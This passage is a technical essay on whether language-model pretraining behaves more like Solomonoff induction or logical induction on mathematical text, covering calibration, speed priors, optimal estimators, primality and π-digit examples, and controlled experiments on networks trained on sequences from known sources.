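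People have written down only a tiny fraction of the theorems of arithmetic, so a training corpus never settles most of them, and a trader who bets on one of those never gets paid. Errors in the corpus are a worse problem. If a textbook calls 1,003 composite and a forum post calls it prime, the corpus settles the same bet both ways, and a trader who knows the factors loses money on the forum post. Training on machine-checked proofs would remove most of the errors, but not the omissions.

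### Days

Each day, a logical inductor has more theorems and may take longer to compute its prices. Training steps resemble days in that each step brings new text and the parameters change in response. But the network does about the same amount of computation per token throughout training.

When a model writes out its reasoning, a line such as "17 × 59 = 1,003" works like a newly proved sentence in logical induction, except that it may be false. And if the model habitually overrates the chance that a number is prime, no update corrects that habit while it reasons. The guarantee for a logical inductor also concerns the limit of infinitely many days, but a model has only finitely many steps, whether we count training steps or reasoning steps as days.

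### Traders

Gradient descent has no traders, but for a yes-or-no prediction, the slope of the loss equals a trader's profit. The last layer of the network converts a number called the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, into a probability v. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The slope of the log loss with respect to the logit, using natural logarithms, is then v − y, which is also the profit of a trader who sells a note at price v and later pays out y.

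In the earlier example of numbers ending in 5, if the network gives "prime" a probability of 30% after each number and the text always has "composite", the slope is 0.3 every time. Gradient descent then keeps pushing the logit down, as if a trader were selling. If the text instead has "prime" in 30% of cases, the slope is 0.3 in seven cases out of ten and −0.7 in the other three, so the pushes cancel.

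A theorem supports this resemblance, at least in simple settings. Zang and Andrade, writing for the AI company Gensyn, summarise work by Chen and Vaughan on automated market makers, programs that quote prices and adjust them as people trade. Each market maker of a certain class corresponds to an online learning algorithm, and one, the quadratic market scoring rule, corresponds to online gradient descent. If the market maker can lose only a bounded amount of money, the learner's regret, its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, is of order √T over T rounds. The average regret per round therefore approaches zero as T grows.

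This guarantee doesn't apply to language models. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018) explains that online gradient descent has vanishing regret on convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, but a deep network's loss is not convex. The guarantee also compares the learner only with fixed settings of its own parameters, while a logical inductor must not be exploitable by any polynomial-time trader. A trader can profit from a pattern that requires more computation than the network does per token, such as divisibility by a large prime, even when gradient descent has no useful adjustment to make.

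The same paper's main result is that online gradient descent can carry out any computation that needs only polynomial memory, even when training a network with one hidden layer. Parameter updates could therefore, in principle, implement a theorem prover, but there is no reason to think that training on ordinary text makes them do so.

### Calibration from log loss

A better argument for the logical-induction reading depends on the predictor that training ends with rather than on how training works. If no simple correction to a predictor's probabilities would lower its log loss, the predictor is calibrated. Equivalently, a certain kind of trader cannot exploit it.

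A predictor is calibrated if about 40% of the events to which it gives a 40% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. If 60% of those events happen instead, its expected log loss on them is 1.088 bits, and replacing every 40% with 60% would lower it to 0.971 bits. A predictor can reduce its expected loss by adjusting its probabilities in this way if and only if it is miscalibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove this equivalence in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* for every strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability.

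A network can't be expected to make arbitrary corrections, so they restrict the corrections to gradual ones. For log loss, a correction may move the logit by up to 4, and the size of the move may change by at most 1 when the logit itself changes by 1. If g is the largest saving that any such correction can achieve, using natural logarithms, then

smooth calibration error ≤ √(g/2).

When the best correction saves only 0.0002 (about 0.0003 bits), the error is at most 0.01.

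The smooth calibration error is the largest possible average of (y − v) × η(v), where η is a function of the predicted probability v that takes values between −1 and 1 and changes gradually. In market terms, y − v is the profit on a note bought at price v, and η(v) is the number of notes a trader buys at that price (or sells, if it is negative). An error of 0.01 means that no such trader can average a profit of more than a cent per prediction.

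This trader is much weaker than those in logical induction. It could make almost nothing from a model that gave every number near 1,003 a 14% chance of being prime, because that model would be roughly calibrated, but a trader who checked the last digit could profit heavily. Błasiok and colleagues also describe a related result of theirs for stronger opponents, in which minimising squared loss over sufficiently deep networks leads to multicalibration. Here that means calibration even within groups of cases that a smaller network can pick out. A large network trained this way would thus resemble a market that no small network can beat, including one that checks last digits.

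#### Do real networks reach this point?

Minimising log loss does not always produce calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, x, and two equally likely outcomes, 0 and 1. When the outcome is 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and when it is 1, x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability that the outcome is 1 is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% when x is between −1 and 1, and 100% when x is above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve that minimises log loss is badly calibrated. A gradual correction to its predictions would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent the corrected predictions.

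A deep network can usually correct its own predictions by using an extra layer or two. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if adding a layer would noticeably improve a leading model, its developers would already have added it. They also conjecture that gradient descent finds such easy improvements by itself, though they describe this as speculative. Their proof covers training with an explicit penalty on complexity. If a correction adds at most one unit of complexity and the penalty is λ per unit, the minimiser of squared loss plus penalty has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ.

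These results require that no correction lowers the loss on new data. A network that memorises a small training set can have a very low training loss and still be overconfident on new examples. Błasiok and colleagues explain the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers this way. Language models are typically trained on most of their text only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. The proofs cover only yes-or-no outcomes, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens. Błasiok and colleagues expect the results to extend to more than two outcomes, but leave the proof to later work.

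### Tokens and truth

Even if a language model met all these conditions, it would be calibrated about which token comes next, whereas a logical inductor's notes pay out according to whether a sentence is true. Making the traders stronger would not remove this difference.

Suppose that in the training text, "Is 1,003 prime?" is followed by "Yes" 30% of the time, and "Does 17 divide 1,003?" is followed by "Yes" 90% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model gives these two probabilities. Treated as credences, they add up to 120%, though at most one of the two statements can be true. If a trader sold a note on each statement at these prices, and each note paid $1 if its statement was true, the trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, making 20 cents. If each note instead paid $1 when the writer answered "Yes", the trader would pay out $1.20 on average and make no profit on average.

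Training doesn't correct this incoherence. The model could make the pair coherent by lowering its 30% to 10%, but this would raise its log loss by 0.22 bits on every question of the first kind. Log loss scores the two answers together only if they occur in the same text.

Logically related claims sometimes appear in the same document. Writers seldom state that 17 divides 1,003 and then call 1,003 prime a line later, so a model lowers its log loss by giving "prime" a low probability once the factor is in its context. Next-token training therefore rewards consistency with what a document has already stated. It does not comparably reward consistency between answers in separate documents, which a logical inductor needs.

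Calibration and logical induction also treat rare topics differently. Calibration is an average over the text distribution, so a topic that makes up a millionth of the corpus hardly affects it, much as rare sources hardly affect the average loss in Li and Teng's theorem. A logical inductor must eventually assign good probabilities even to an obscure family of sentences, because otherwise a trader who specialises in that family could exploit the market.

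### Logical uncertainty as sequence prediction

Researchers treated logical uncertainty as a prediction problem before logical induction existed. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, consider the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, written in an arrow notation for repeated powers. With one arrow the number is 3³, or 27. With two it is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. With three it is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high, and we will probably never know its first digit.

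The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are all powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so the first digit is 1 with frequency log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. An algorithm passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. An algorithm could pass by having this answer built in, so a generalised test covers every irreducible pattern. An irreducible pattern is an easily recognised family of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin, in that no quick program can select a subfamily where the frequency of true sentences stays noticeably different from that of the whole family.

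Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that passes the test. For each candidate probability, it searches for a short program that picks out a reference class containing the sentence in question. It then uses other programs to search for a part of this class where the share of true sentences, among those proved or disproved so far, differs noticeably from the candidate probability. The algorithm outputs the candidate with the least evidence against it. They left open whether an algorithm could pass the test and also converge to coherent probabilities. Logical inductors, introduced the following year, do both.

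Next-token training should do reasonably well on the easier part of this task. If a corpus contains many true statements about first digits, a network that cannot compute the digits lowers its log loss by learning Benford's frequencies. But the corpus does not contain the answer for three arrows, so the network's probability there does not affect its log loss. The algorithm provably extends the frequency to such cases, whereas there is no such guarantee that the network will generalise.

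#### Answers that arrive late

In mathematics, the answer to a hard question may come long after the prediction. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a forecaster that observes the results of small computations and must predict the results of larger ones. One example is whether the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. A good forecaster should assign this a probability of about 10% until it has time to compute the digit.

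They show that long delays make total loss a poor guide to skill. For example, forecasters might have to predict a series of fair coin flips, the first once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, learning each result only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%, which gives a squared loss of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler instead always forecasts heads with certainty. If the first three coins land tails, the gambler has lost 111 and the sensible forecaster 27.75. If the fourth lands heads, the gambler loses nothing on its thousand predictions, while the sensible forecaster loses another 250. The gambler now has the lower total loss, 111 to 277.75, despite having no skill.

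Their algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters on a sparse selection of predictions. It counts a new prediction only if the answer to the last counted one had already arrived, so in the example each coin counts once. When one of the available forecasters is optimal, EvOp eventually predicts as well as that forecaster. But convergence may be extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds weak is "an understatement". They also see no reason to expect the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to about 1.

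Next-token training avoids the delay because the text supplies the next token at once, but this means the network is scored on what people wrote about the digit of π, whether or not they had computed it. The gambler's problem can still appear in another form. If ten thousand documents repeat the same guess about an open conjecture, log loss counts the guess ten thousand times, though all the copies concern a single mathematical question that has not been settled.

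### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) describes another ideal for limited computation, one that needs neither traders nor a deductive process. It begins with a bet on whether the licence plate number 7614829 is prime. Estimating as the mathematician did for 1,003, Kosoy stops after trying 5 as a divisor and puts the probability at about 22%. (The number is not prime, since it equals 271 × 28,099.) To define what makes such an estimate good, Kosoy considers a distribution of questions instead of a single number.

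Let f(x) be 1 if the correct answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε.

The averages are over questions drawn from the distribution, and ε becomes negligible as the questions get larger. P may have a large error, as long as no other efficient program does appreciably better. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), some questions have definite answers even though the optimal estimate for them is always 1/2.

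Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, and if no question can have both of two properties, the sum of their optimal estimates is an optimal estimate that a question has one or the other. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average.

Kosoy also proves that such an estimator exists, in a slightly weaker sense, whenever an efficient program can produce random questions together with answers that are right on average. Producing a question with its answer can be far easier than answering a given question. Someone who multiplies 17 by 59 to get 1,003 for an exercise knows that it is composite without trying any divisors. Kosoy's construction of the estimator looks a lot like training. It samples questions with answers, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and keeps the program with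 the smallest total squared error. With a limit of 20 bits, it would test about two million programs on 160,000 questions.

Kosoy's approach fits next-token training on mathematical text better than logical induction does. Kosoy's approach and next-token training both minimise an average loss over sampled examples, limit the computation available for each answer, and work without a list of all theorems. Kosoy uses squared loss instead of log loss, but this difference is minor because both reward giving the true probability. A larger difference is that Kosoy's construction tries every short program, while gradient descent adjusts a single network and may miss a better predictor.

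Human errors still break the match, because the theorem needs sampled answers that are right on average.

Coherence also depends on the distribution, because Kosoy's rule for adding estimates applies when both questions concern numbers drawn from the same distribution. If a corpus contained correctly answered questions about primality and about divisibility by 17 for the same numbers, an optimal estimator's answers would be nearly consistent on average. In real text, questions about primality tend to feature numbers that look prime, and questions about divisibility feature others. Two estimators, each optimal for one set of questions, could therefore give incompatible answers about 1,003.

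The definition also doesn't cover everything that a logical inductor assigns a probability to. Kosoy doubts that a single open statement such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows how long it would take to settle. A language model asked about that statement will still give a probability to the next word, but optimality over a distribution of questions constrains that one answer almost not at all.

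## What each reading predicts for mathematical text

An experiment can decide between the two readings only where they predict different probabilities. Such cases are fewer than one might expect, because a text predictor with limited computation time is unsure of many of the same things as a logical inductor.

### Digits of π

A predictor that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 loses log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, on each one, or about 3,322 bits on 1,000 digits of π. If the shortest program that prints π is 500 bits long, then by dominance the Solomonoff predictor M loses at most 500 bits in total, however many digits it predicts. The uniform predictor exceeds that total by the 151st digit, so M must start doing better than chance before then, and it loses almost nothing on the later digits. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the same behaviour in terms of errors, stating that Solomonoff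 induction makes fewer than N errors on the output of an N-bit program and then predicts perfectly.

A logical inductor prices sentences such as "the nth digit of π is a 7". It learns the values of the early digits, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, and a trader with such a program would profit if those sentences were priced at 10%. Remote digits, such as the 10^1,000,000th, take far too long to compute. If no efficient method singles out the 7s among such digits, a theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues on pseudorandom sequences implies that the price settles near 10%. It stays there until the deductive process reaches the digit, then moves to 0 or 1.

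M's loss therefore comes at the start of the string, while many programs still fit the data, whereas a logical inductor's comes at the end, on digits it has not yet had time to compute. If it has computed the first 600 digits, its loss is almost zero on those and 1,329 bits on the other 400.

### Primality

The natural logarithm of 10²⁰ is 46.05, so about 1 in 46 numbers near 10²⁰ is prime, a share of 0.0217. Numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 make up 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5, or 4/15, of the total, and they include every prime of this size. A reasoner who has tried only these three divisors on a number N near 10²⁰, and found that none divides it, should therefore put the probability that N is prime at 0.0217 ÷ (4/15), or about 8.1%. Trying every prime below 100 without finding a divisor would raise the probability to 18%.

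A text predictor must instead estimate how often writers follow "N is" with "prime" when N is such a number. Primes are more interesting than composites, so suppose a given prime of this size is ten times as likely to appear in such a sentence as a given composite. The odds of 0.081 to 0.919 then become 0.81 to 0.919, a probability of 47%. On this text, a predictor that kept to 8.1% would have a loss about 0.77 bits per statement higher than one that gave 47%, so training would push it towards 47%. An experimenter can remove this bias towards primes by choosing the training data, as in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025), where the training sequence covers the integers from 2 to 10¹¹.

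Neither ideal would stay at 8.1%. M has unlimited computation, so it can test whether N is prime, and its only remaining doubt is whether the author made a mistake. A logical inductor eventually reaches the same answer, because efficient primality tests exist and a trader could run one. A probability of 8.1% suits a reasoner without enough time to run such a test, such as a network that has to answer in a single pass. Writers' preference for primes likewise affects a text predictor only while it cannot work out whether N is prime.

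*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents of the form "The prime factors of m are p × q". They are easy to write, since an author can pick two random primes and multiply them. But a predictor that could efficiently sample the correct continuation for any m could also factor m efficiently, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. If p and q have 100 digits each, there are about 3.9 × 10⁹⁷ possible primes, so an efficient predictor could lose up to 324 bits on the first factor. M would lose almost nothing, because m determines its factors.

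Finzi and colleagues use the same example to show that order matters. If the two primes come first, a predictor needs only multiplication to get the product. Shannon entropy is the same in both orders, but an efficient predictor has a higher loss in bits when the product comes first. Predicting what the author will write here depends entirely on a mathematical fact, so even a pure text predictor has to handle logical uncertainty.

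### Statements about the same fact

After the words "N is", the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 by construction. A test of whether a model assigns consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation therefore has to use separate questions, such as "Is N prime?" and "Is N composite?"

A logical inductor predicts what is true. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each group is provably true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the prices in each group approaches 1, even while nobody can tell which sentence is true. The result extends to other linear constraints. If exactly three sentences out of every seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3.

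A text predictor predicts how writers answer each question. Suppose that people who ask "Is N prime?" favour primes by the same factor of ten, while people who ask "Is N composite?" pick their numbers without regard to primality. If the writers always answer correctly, "Yes" follows the first question 47% of the time and the second 92% of the time. A predictor that cannot test N minimises its log loss by giving these probabilities, which add up to 139%.

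The two readings also differ on equivalent statements. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Another version holds that every whole number above 5 is the sum of three primes, and a proof that the two are equivalent takes a few lines. Once the deductive process has found that proof, traders close any gap between the two prices. A text predictor instead gives each version a probability equal to the rate at which authors who use that wording affirm it. If one wording is more common in popular articles and the other in histories of mathematics, the two probabilities can differ permanently.

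### Errors and new lemmas

Beginners in algebra often write that (x + y)² equals x² + y². A text predictor should give this mistake a probability that matches the share of authors who make it, even if it can refute the formula, because it predicts what people write. That share is higher on a page that already contains other beginners' mistakes. A logical inductor's probability for the general identity goes to 0 however many authors make the mistake, because x = y = 1 gives 4 on one side and 2 on the other.

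A newly proved lemma may not distinguish the two readings, because it can change the odds by the same factor under both. Suppose the text proves, before asking whether N is prime, that N has no prime factor below 100. The reasoner who began at 8.1% should move to 18%. The text predictor that began at 47% should move to 69%, provided that writers choose numbers based only on whether they are prime. Both updates multiply the odds that N is prime by about 2.5.

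M, by contrast, would learn nothing about N from this lemma, because it could already have worked out the lemma itself. It would learn only that the author cares about small factors. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which they were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. Such a change makes sense only for a reasoner with limited time.

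The two readings make different predictions about lemmas that nobody has proved. A text predictor should rely on a bare assertion to the extent that similar writers are usually right. A logical inductor relies on what its deductive process has proved, though it can also learn to rely on a source. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. If an efficient program keeps producing true statements without proofs, the probability the inductor assigns to each new statement approaches 1 long before the statement is proved.

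A Bayesian mixture would also give more weight to a source with a good record. But the inductor scores that record against proofs, while the text predictor scores it against what other authors go on to write. An experimenter could present the same lemma with a valid proof and with a subtly broken one in the same style. If the model's responses differed, that would show that the validity of the proof matters, which fits logical induction better. The result would not be decisive, because authors are also more likely to retract or correct a lemma whose proof is broken.

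### A Solomonoff predictor with limited time

M includes every program, however long it takes to run, so it has no logical uncertainty. A network does a fixed amount of computation per token. If it gives each possible value of the 10^1,000,000th digit of π a probability of 1/10, it differs from M, but so would any feasible predictor. A fair test has to compare logical induction with a version of Solomonoff induction that also has limited time.

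#### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a version in 2002, called the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant of their own:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) ÷ t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. A program's penalty in bits is therefore its length plus log₂ t, so doubling the running time adds one bit. Schmidhuber's original is the same sum, up to a constant factor, except that it counts the length twice.

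The speed prior still learns to predict the digits of π. If the 500-bit program takes a million steps to print 1,000 digits, its total is 500 + 20 = 520 bits, far below the 3,322 bits needed to write out the digits directly. Filan and colleagues prove that on any fixed sequence computable in polynomial time, both priors make a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

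The result is different for a single remote digit. Known methods need at least 10^1,000,000 steps to find the 10^1,000,000th digit, which carries a penalty of about 3.3 million bits. The penalty for guessing, with all ten digits treated as equally likely, is 3.3 bits. The programs that compute the digit therefore have almost no weight, and a predictor that has seen enough comparable digits will give each value a probability of about 1/10, as the logical inductor does.

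However, the speed prior limits the running time of the source, not of the predictor. The pseudorandom generator from the earlier example stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. If the generator is a 1,000-bit program and runs for a billion steps, then for a program with the right seed built in, the length plus the base-2 log of the running time is about 1,000 + 128 + 30 = 1,158 bits. The speed prior's total loss on the string therefore cannot exceed about 1,158 bits, although no efficient predictor could get its loss much below a million bits.

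The speed prior can do this because computing it takes so long. Filan and colleagues give algorithms that take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their own. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely. If one could, a program could use it to print, at each step, the bit with the lower probability under the prior. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the prior should make few errors on it, yet its prediction would be wrong at every step.

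Filan and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one by Vovk (1989), whose predictor does run in polynomial time. Vovk fixes in advance how much time a source may take and how many bits of its program it may read. The predictor succeeds on every source within those limits, but may fail on a source that needs slightly more time. A network is closer to Vovk's predictor, because its designers also fix its computation in advance.

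#### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues put the limit on the predictor itself. For a dataset X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for X, and draw samples from its own distribution, within T steps. From these they choose the one that minimises

length of P + expected log loss of P on X.

The expected log loss of the chosen program is the time-bounded entropy of X, which measures how unpredictable the data remain at that level of computation. The program's length is the epiplexity of X, which measures how much structure a predictor with that much time can usefully learn.

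Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy of almost its full length for polynomial-time predictors, and epiplexity of hardly more than a constant. Levin complexity, the measure behind the speed prior, adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. They note that it stays low on such strings.

For 1,000 digits of π, the time-bounded entropy depends on T. If T is long enough to compute the digits, the best program is the 500-bit one and the entropy is close to zero. If T is shorter and the digits appear only once, the best program is a very short one that gives each digit probability 1/10, and the entropy is 3,322 bits. But if the dataset contains the digits several times, a program can store them. Storing them takes about 3,322 bits once and saves 3,322 bits on every copy, so it shortens the total description from about the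 second copy on.

The first 1,000 digits of π appear on many websites and in many books, so a network can predict them from memory. Low loss on those digits supports neither reading. A test needs digits that the training text does not contain, such as those of the square root of an arbitrary large number.

### Which differences remain

When computation time is limited under both readings, several of their predictions become the same. Under either reading, each possible value of a remote digit of π gets a probability of about 1/10. If authors chose their numbers at random, the single-pass probability that N is prime would be about 8.1% under both. The factors of a large m remain uncertain under both, and a valid lemma multiplies the odds by the same amount. A network that behaves in these ways has limited computation and good statistics, which is compatible with both readings.

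The two ideals also have much in common when time is unlimited. Suppose a logical inductor's language has one symbol for each bit of some data, and the axioms imply nothing about these symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's limiting probabilities for strings of these bits dominate M, while M does not dominate them. A logical inductor is therefore also a universal predictor of data in the limit.

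The main remaining difference is coherence. A text predictor can become coherent only as a by-product of getting the answers right. If it can test whether N is prime, and the text it predicts has no mistakes, its probabilities of "yes" to "Is N prime?" and "Is N composite?" are 1 for the true statement and 0 for the false one, which add up to 1. If it cannot test N, they can add up to 139%. A logical inductor's probabilities come to add up to 1 even when it has no idea which answer is correct. Telling the two readings apart therefore requires questions the model cannot answer, because coherent answers to easy questions fit both.

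A time limit can even make a text predictor less coherent. Finzi and colleagues consider a one-way permutation f, a function that rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If a random string x comes first, an efficient predictor loses about n bits on x and almost none on f(x). If f(x) comes first, the predictor loses about n bits on f(x), plus a further loss on x that grows faster than log n. Bayes' theorem requires the pair to have the same probability in both orders, so an efficient predictor that fits the easy order well must violate the theorem for some x.

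This is evidence against any feasible network being exactly Bayesian across all orders of the same data. It gives little support to the logical-induction reading, because the joint probabilities involved are around 2⁻ⁿ, too small for a trader to make much money from the discrepancy. Only large violations, such as the one of 39 percentage points in the primality example, matter for logical induction.

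In the table below, the Solomonoff column assumes a text predictor with limited time, and the figures come from the examples above.

| Case | Solomonoff reading | Logical-induction reading | Observation that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote digits of π | About 1/10 for each value | About 1/10 for each value, until deduction reaches the digit | None from the digits alone |
| Primality of N near 10²⁰, with no factor 2, 3 or 5 | The rate at which authors call such numbers prime, e.g. 47% | About 8.1% after trying only those divisors | Whether the probability changes when the training text favours primes more or less strongly |
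| Negation | Separate answers need not add up to 1 (e.g. 139%) | Prices add up to about 1 | The total over separate questions that the model cannot answer |
| Equivalent statements | Probability varies with the authors who use each wording | Prices converge once a proof or a learned pattern links the statements | The gap between wordings that rarely occur in the same document |
| Common errors | The share of authors who make the error, which varies with style | The price of the false statement goes to 0 in every style | The effect of style on a false statement that the model can refute |
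| A newly stated lemma | The response depends on how reliable such authors usually are | The response depends on proof, or on a record of statements later proved | The response to valid and subtly broken proofs in the same style |

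## Controlled experiments: networks trained on sequences with a known source

Nobody knows the mixture of sources behind human text, so nobody can calculate how close a language model comes to the best possible predictions. Researchers who generate the training sequences themselves know the sources and can often calculate the ideal predictions exactly. They can then check whether gradient descent gets near the minimum of the loss, which the theory only assumes.

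### Markov sources and random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network. The first was a plain recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The second was an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer. Two more were recurrent networks with a stack or a tape for extra storage, and the last was a transformer. Each kind came in three sizes. The largest transformer had six layers, represented each symbol with 256 numbers, and had a few million parameters. Training took 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences, none longer than 256 symbols.

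Their simplest data came from variable-order Markov sources, which generate each bit by tossing a biased coin that depends on the last few bits. A source might use one coin after a 0, another after 01 and a third after 11. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all such arrangements and all biases, and an algorithm called context tree weighting computes this average efficiently. The largest transformer matched this predictor, and the largest LSTM came close. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst.

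Half of these sources had no contexts and tossed the same biased coin for every bit. An eighth used only the preceding bit, and about 30% used three or more. The average loss therefore depends heavily on easy sources, and under Li and Teng's theorem a predictor can have a low average loss and still fail on rare ones. When Grau-Moya and colleagues separated the results by context length, the small networks did well only on sources with short contexts. The exact predictor is itself a mixture over sources with limited memory, so matching it supports Young and Witbrock's weaker hypothesis, about mixtures over simple machines, but doesn't show that a transformer can approximate the universal mixture.

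To get closer to the universal mixture, Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled random programs in a language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the value there, loop or print. Each program could use 200 memory cells and run for 1,000 steps. They could not compare the networks with the exact Solomonoff predictor, so they calculated an upper limit on its loss from the programs that had produced the outputs. They deleted redundant instructions from each program and counted log₂ 7, or 2.81, bits for each one left. For the output of a 20-instruction program, the limit would be 56 bits, whereas guessing uniformly among the 17 possible symbols would give a loss of 1,046 bits over 256 symbols.

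Every kind of network had a lower loss than this limit, although none received the programs. But the limit is loose, because it counts only one program for each output, while the Solomonoff predictor counts every program that prints it. If a thousand programs of equal length print the same output, the predictor's loss is about 10 bits below the limit. The networks did not beat the mixture that generated the data, because no predictor can have a lower expected loss than that mixture.

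Most of the program data was also easy to predict. Only about one sampled program in 5,000 printed anything irregular, so 64 million sequences would include about 13,000 such outputs. The paper's method for favouring more promising programs was developed too late to be used in these experiments. The networks' excess loss grew with the length of the program that generated the sequence, as expected from the theory.

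A six-layer transformer has too few layers to imitate a 1,000-step program one step per layer. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that wider and deeper networks should approximate Solomonoff induction better, and that shortcuts sometimes let a network use fewer layers than the program has steps. For finite-state automata, they cite a result that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

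Other networks learned fifteen algorithmic tasks at once, including checking parity, reversing a string, multiplying binary numbers and computing square roots. The largest transformer again did best, by a clear margin. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested networks trained only on random programs on these same tasks, and the transformers showed a small gain in accuracy. On the Markov sources, the program-trained LSTMs did better than the transformers.

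Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that the program data had taught the networks widely useful patterns. Their baseline was a predictor that guesses uniformly, and any network that has learned to expect repetition will beat it on data that contain repetition. A fairer baseline would be a network trained on some simpler kind of structured data.

When the researchers extended the sequences to 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256 on all three kinds of data. Their errors were often ten times as large as those of the other networks, of which the LSTMs performed best. A Bayesian mixture's predictions improve on average as a sequence gets longer, so the transformers fell far short of that ideal. This is probably because a transformer receives each symbol's position as part of its input, and positions beyond 256 never occurred in training.

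### GPT-2 on the output of random programs

The LessWrong post that distinguished pretraining from in-context learning also reports the converse experiment. Its author tested GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI had trained on web text, on 10,000 binary outputs of random programs, with no further training. The models received the bits as zeros and ones separated by commas. The author used only the models' probabilities for 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to 1.

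For comparison, the author trained a transformer on random programs, following the method of Grau-Moya and colleagues, and fitted several Markov models to another 10,000 outputs. The purpose-trained transformer had the lowest average loss, but GPT-2 came close, and all the transformers easily beat the Markov models. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they had a slight advantage on long sequences. The author suggests that the larger models may take longer to identify the type of data.

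The project took a week, and the author describes the analysis as a little rushed. The purpose-trained transformer was trained for only 52,000 steps, about a tenth of the original number, although its loss had nearly stopped falling. It also did strangely badly late in the sequences. Most of the outputs were short, so the results for late positions are based on few examples.

A simpler explanation for GPT-2's success is that it noticed when patterns repeated, which could be enough to do well if these binary outputs were about as regular as those of Grau-Moya and colleagues. The many lists and tables in web text would teach a model to do this. A Markov model that looks back only a few bits misses any repetition with a longer period, so it would lose to GPT-2 even if GPT-2 had no general preference for short programs. Reporting the loss separately for the rare irregular outputs would help to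 settle whether this explanation is right.

One commenter on the post gave a different reason for caution, which is that simple patterns occupy more of any sufficiently expressive space of patterns than complicated ones do. Even guessing at random until something fits the data would then give results resembling Solomonoff's. On this view, GPT-2's good score is evidence that its space of patterns is expressive, but little evidence of how it searches that space.

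### Bayesian prediction with few or many training tasks

In theory, a network that fully minimises its loss makes the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture over its training sources, so it can't outperform that mixture on new sources. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that networks can outperform the mixture on new sources because they don't fully minimise their loss.

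Each of their sequences had up to 16 examples. Each example had eight random numbers and a target, which was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight weights defined the task and stayed the same throughout a sequence. The network had to predict the next target from the examples so far, and training minimised its squared error. The researchers used a fixed list of training tasks in each experiment and varied the list's length across experiments.

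They compared the network with two Bayesian predictors. One assumes that the task is on the training list. The other, ridge regression, allows any weights and gives them a Gaussian prior. Suppose each task has a single weight, the training list contains only the weights 1 and 3, and a new task has the weight 2.4. With the noise level used in the experiment, after two examples with input 1 and target 2.4, the list-based predictor assigns 99.8% probability to a weight of 3. Ridge regression estimates 2.13, and further examples bring its estimate closer to 2.4.

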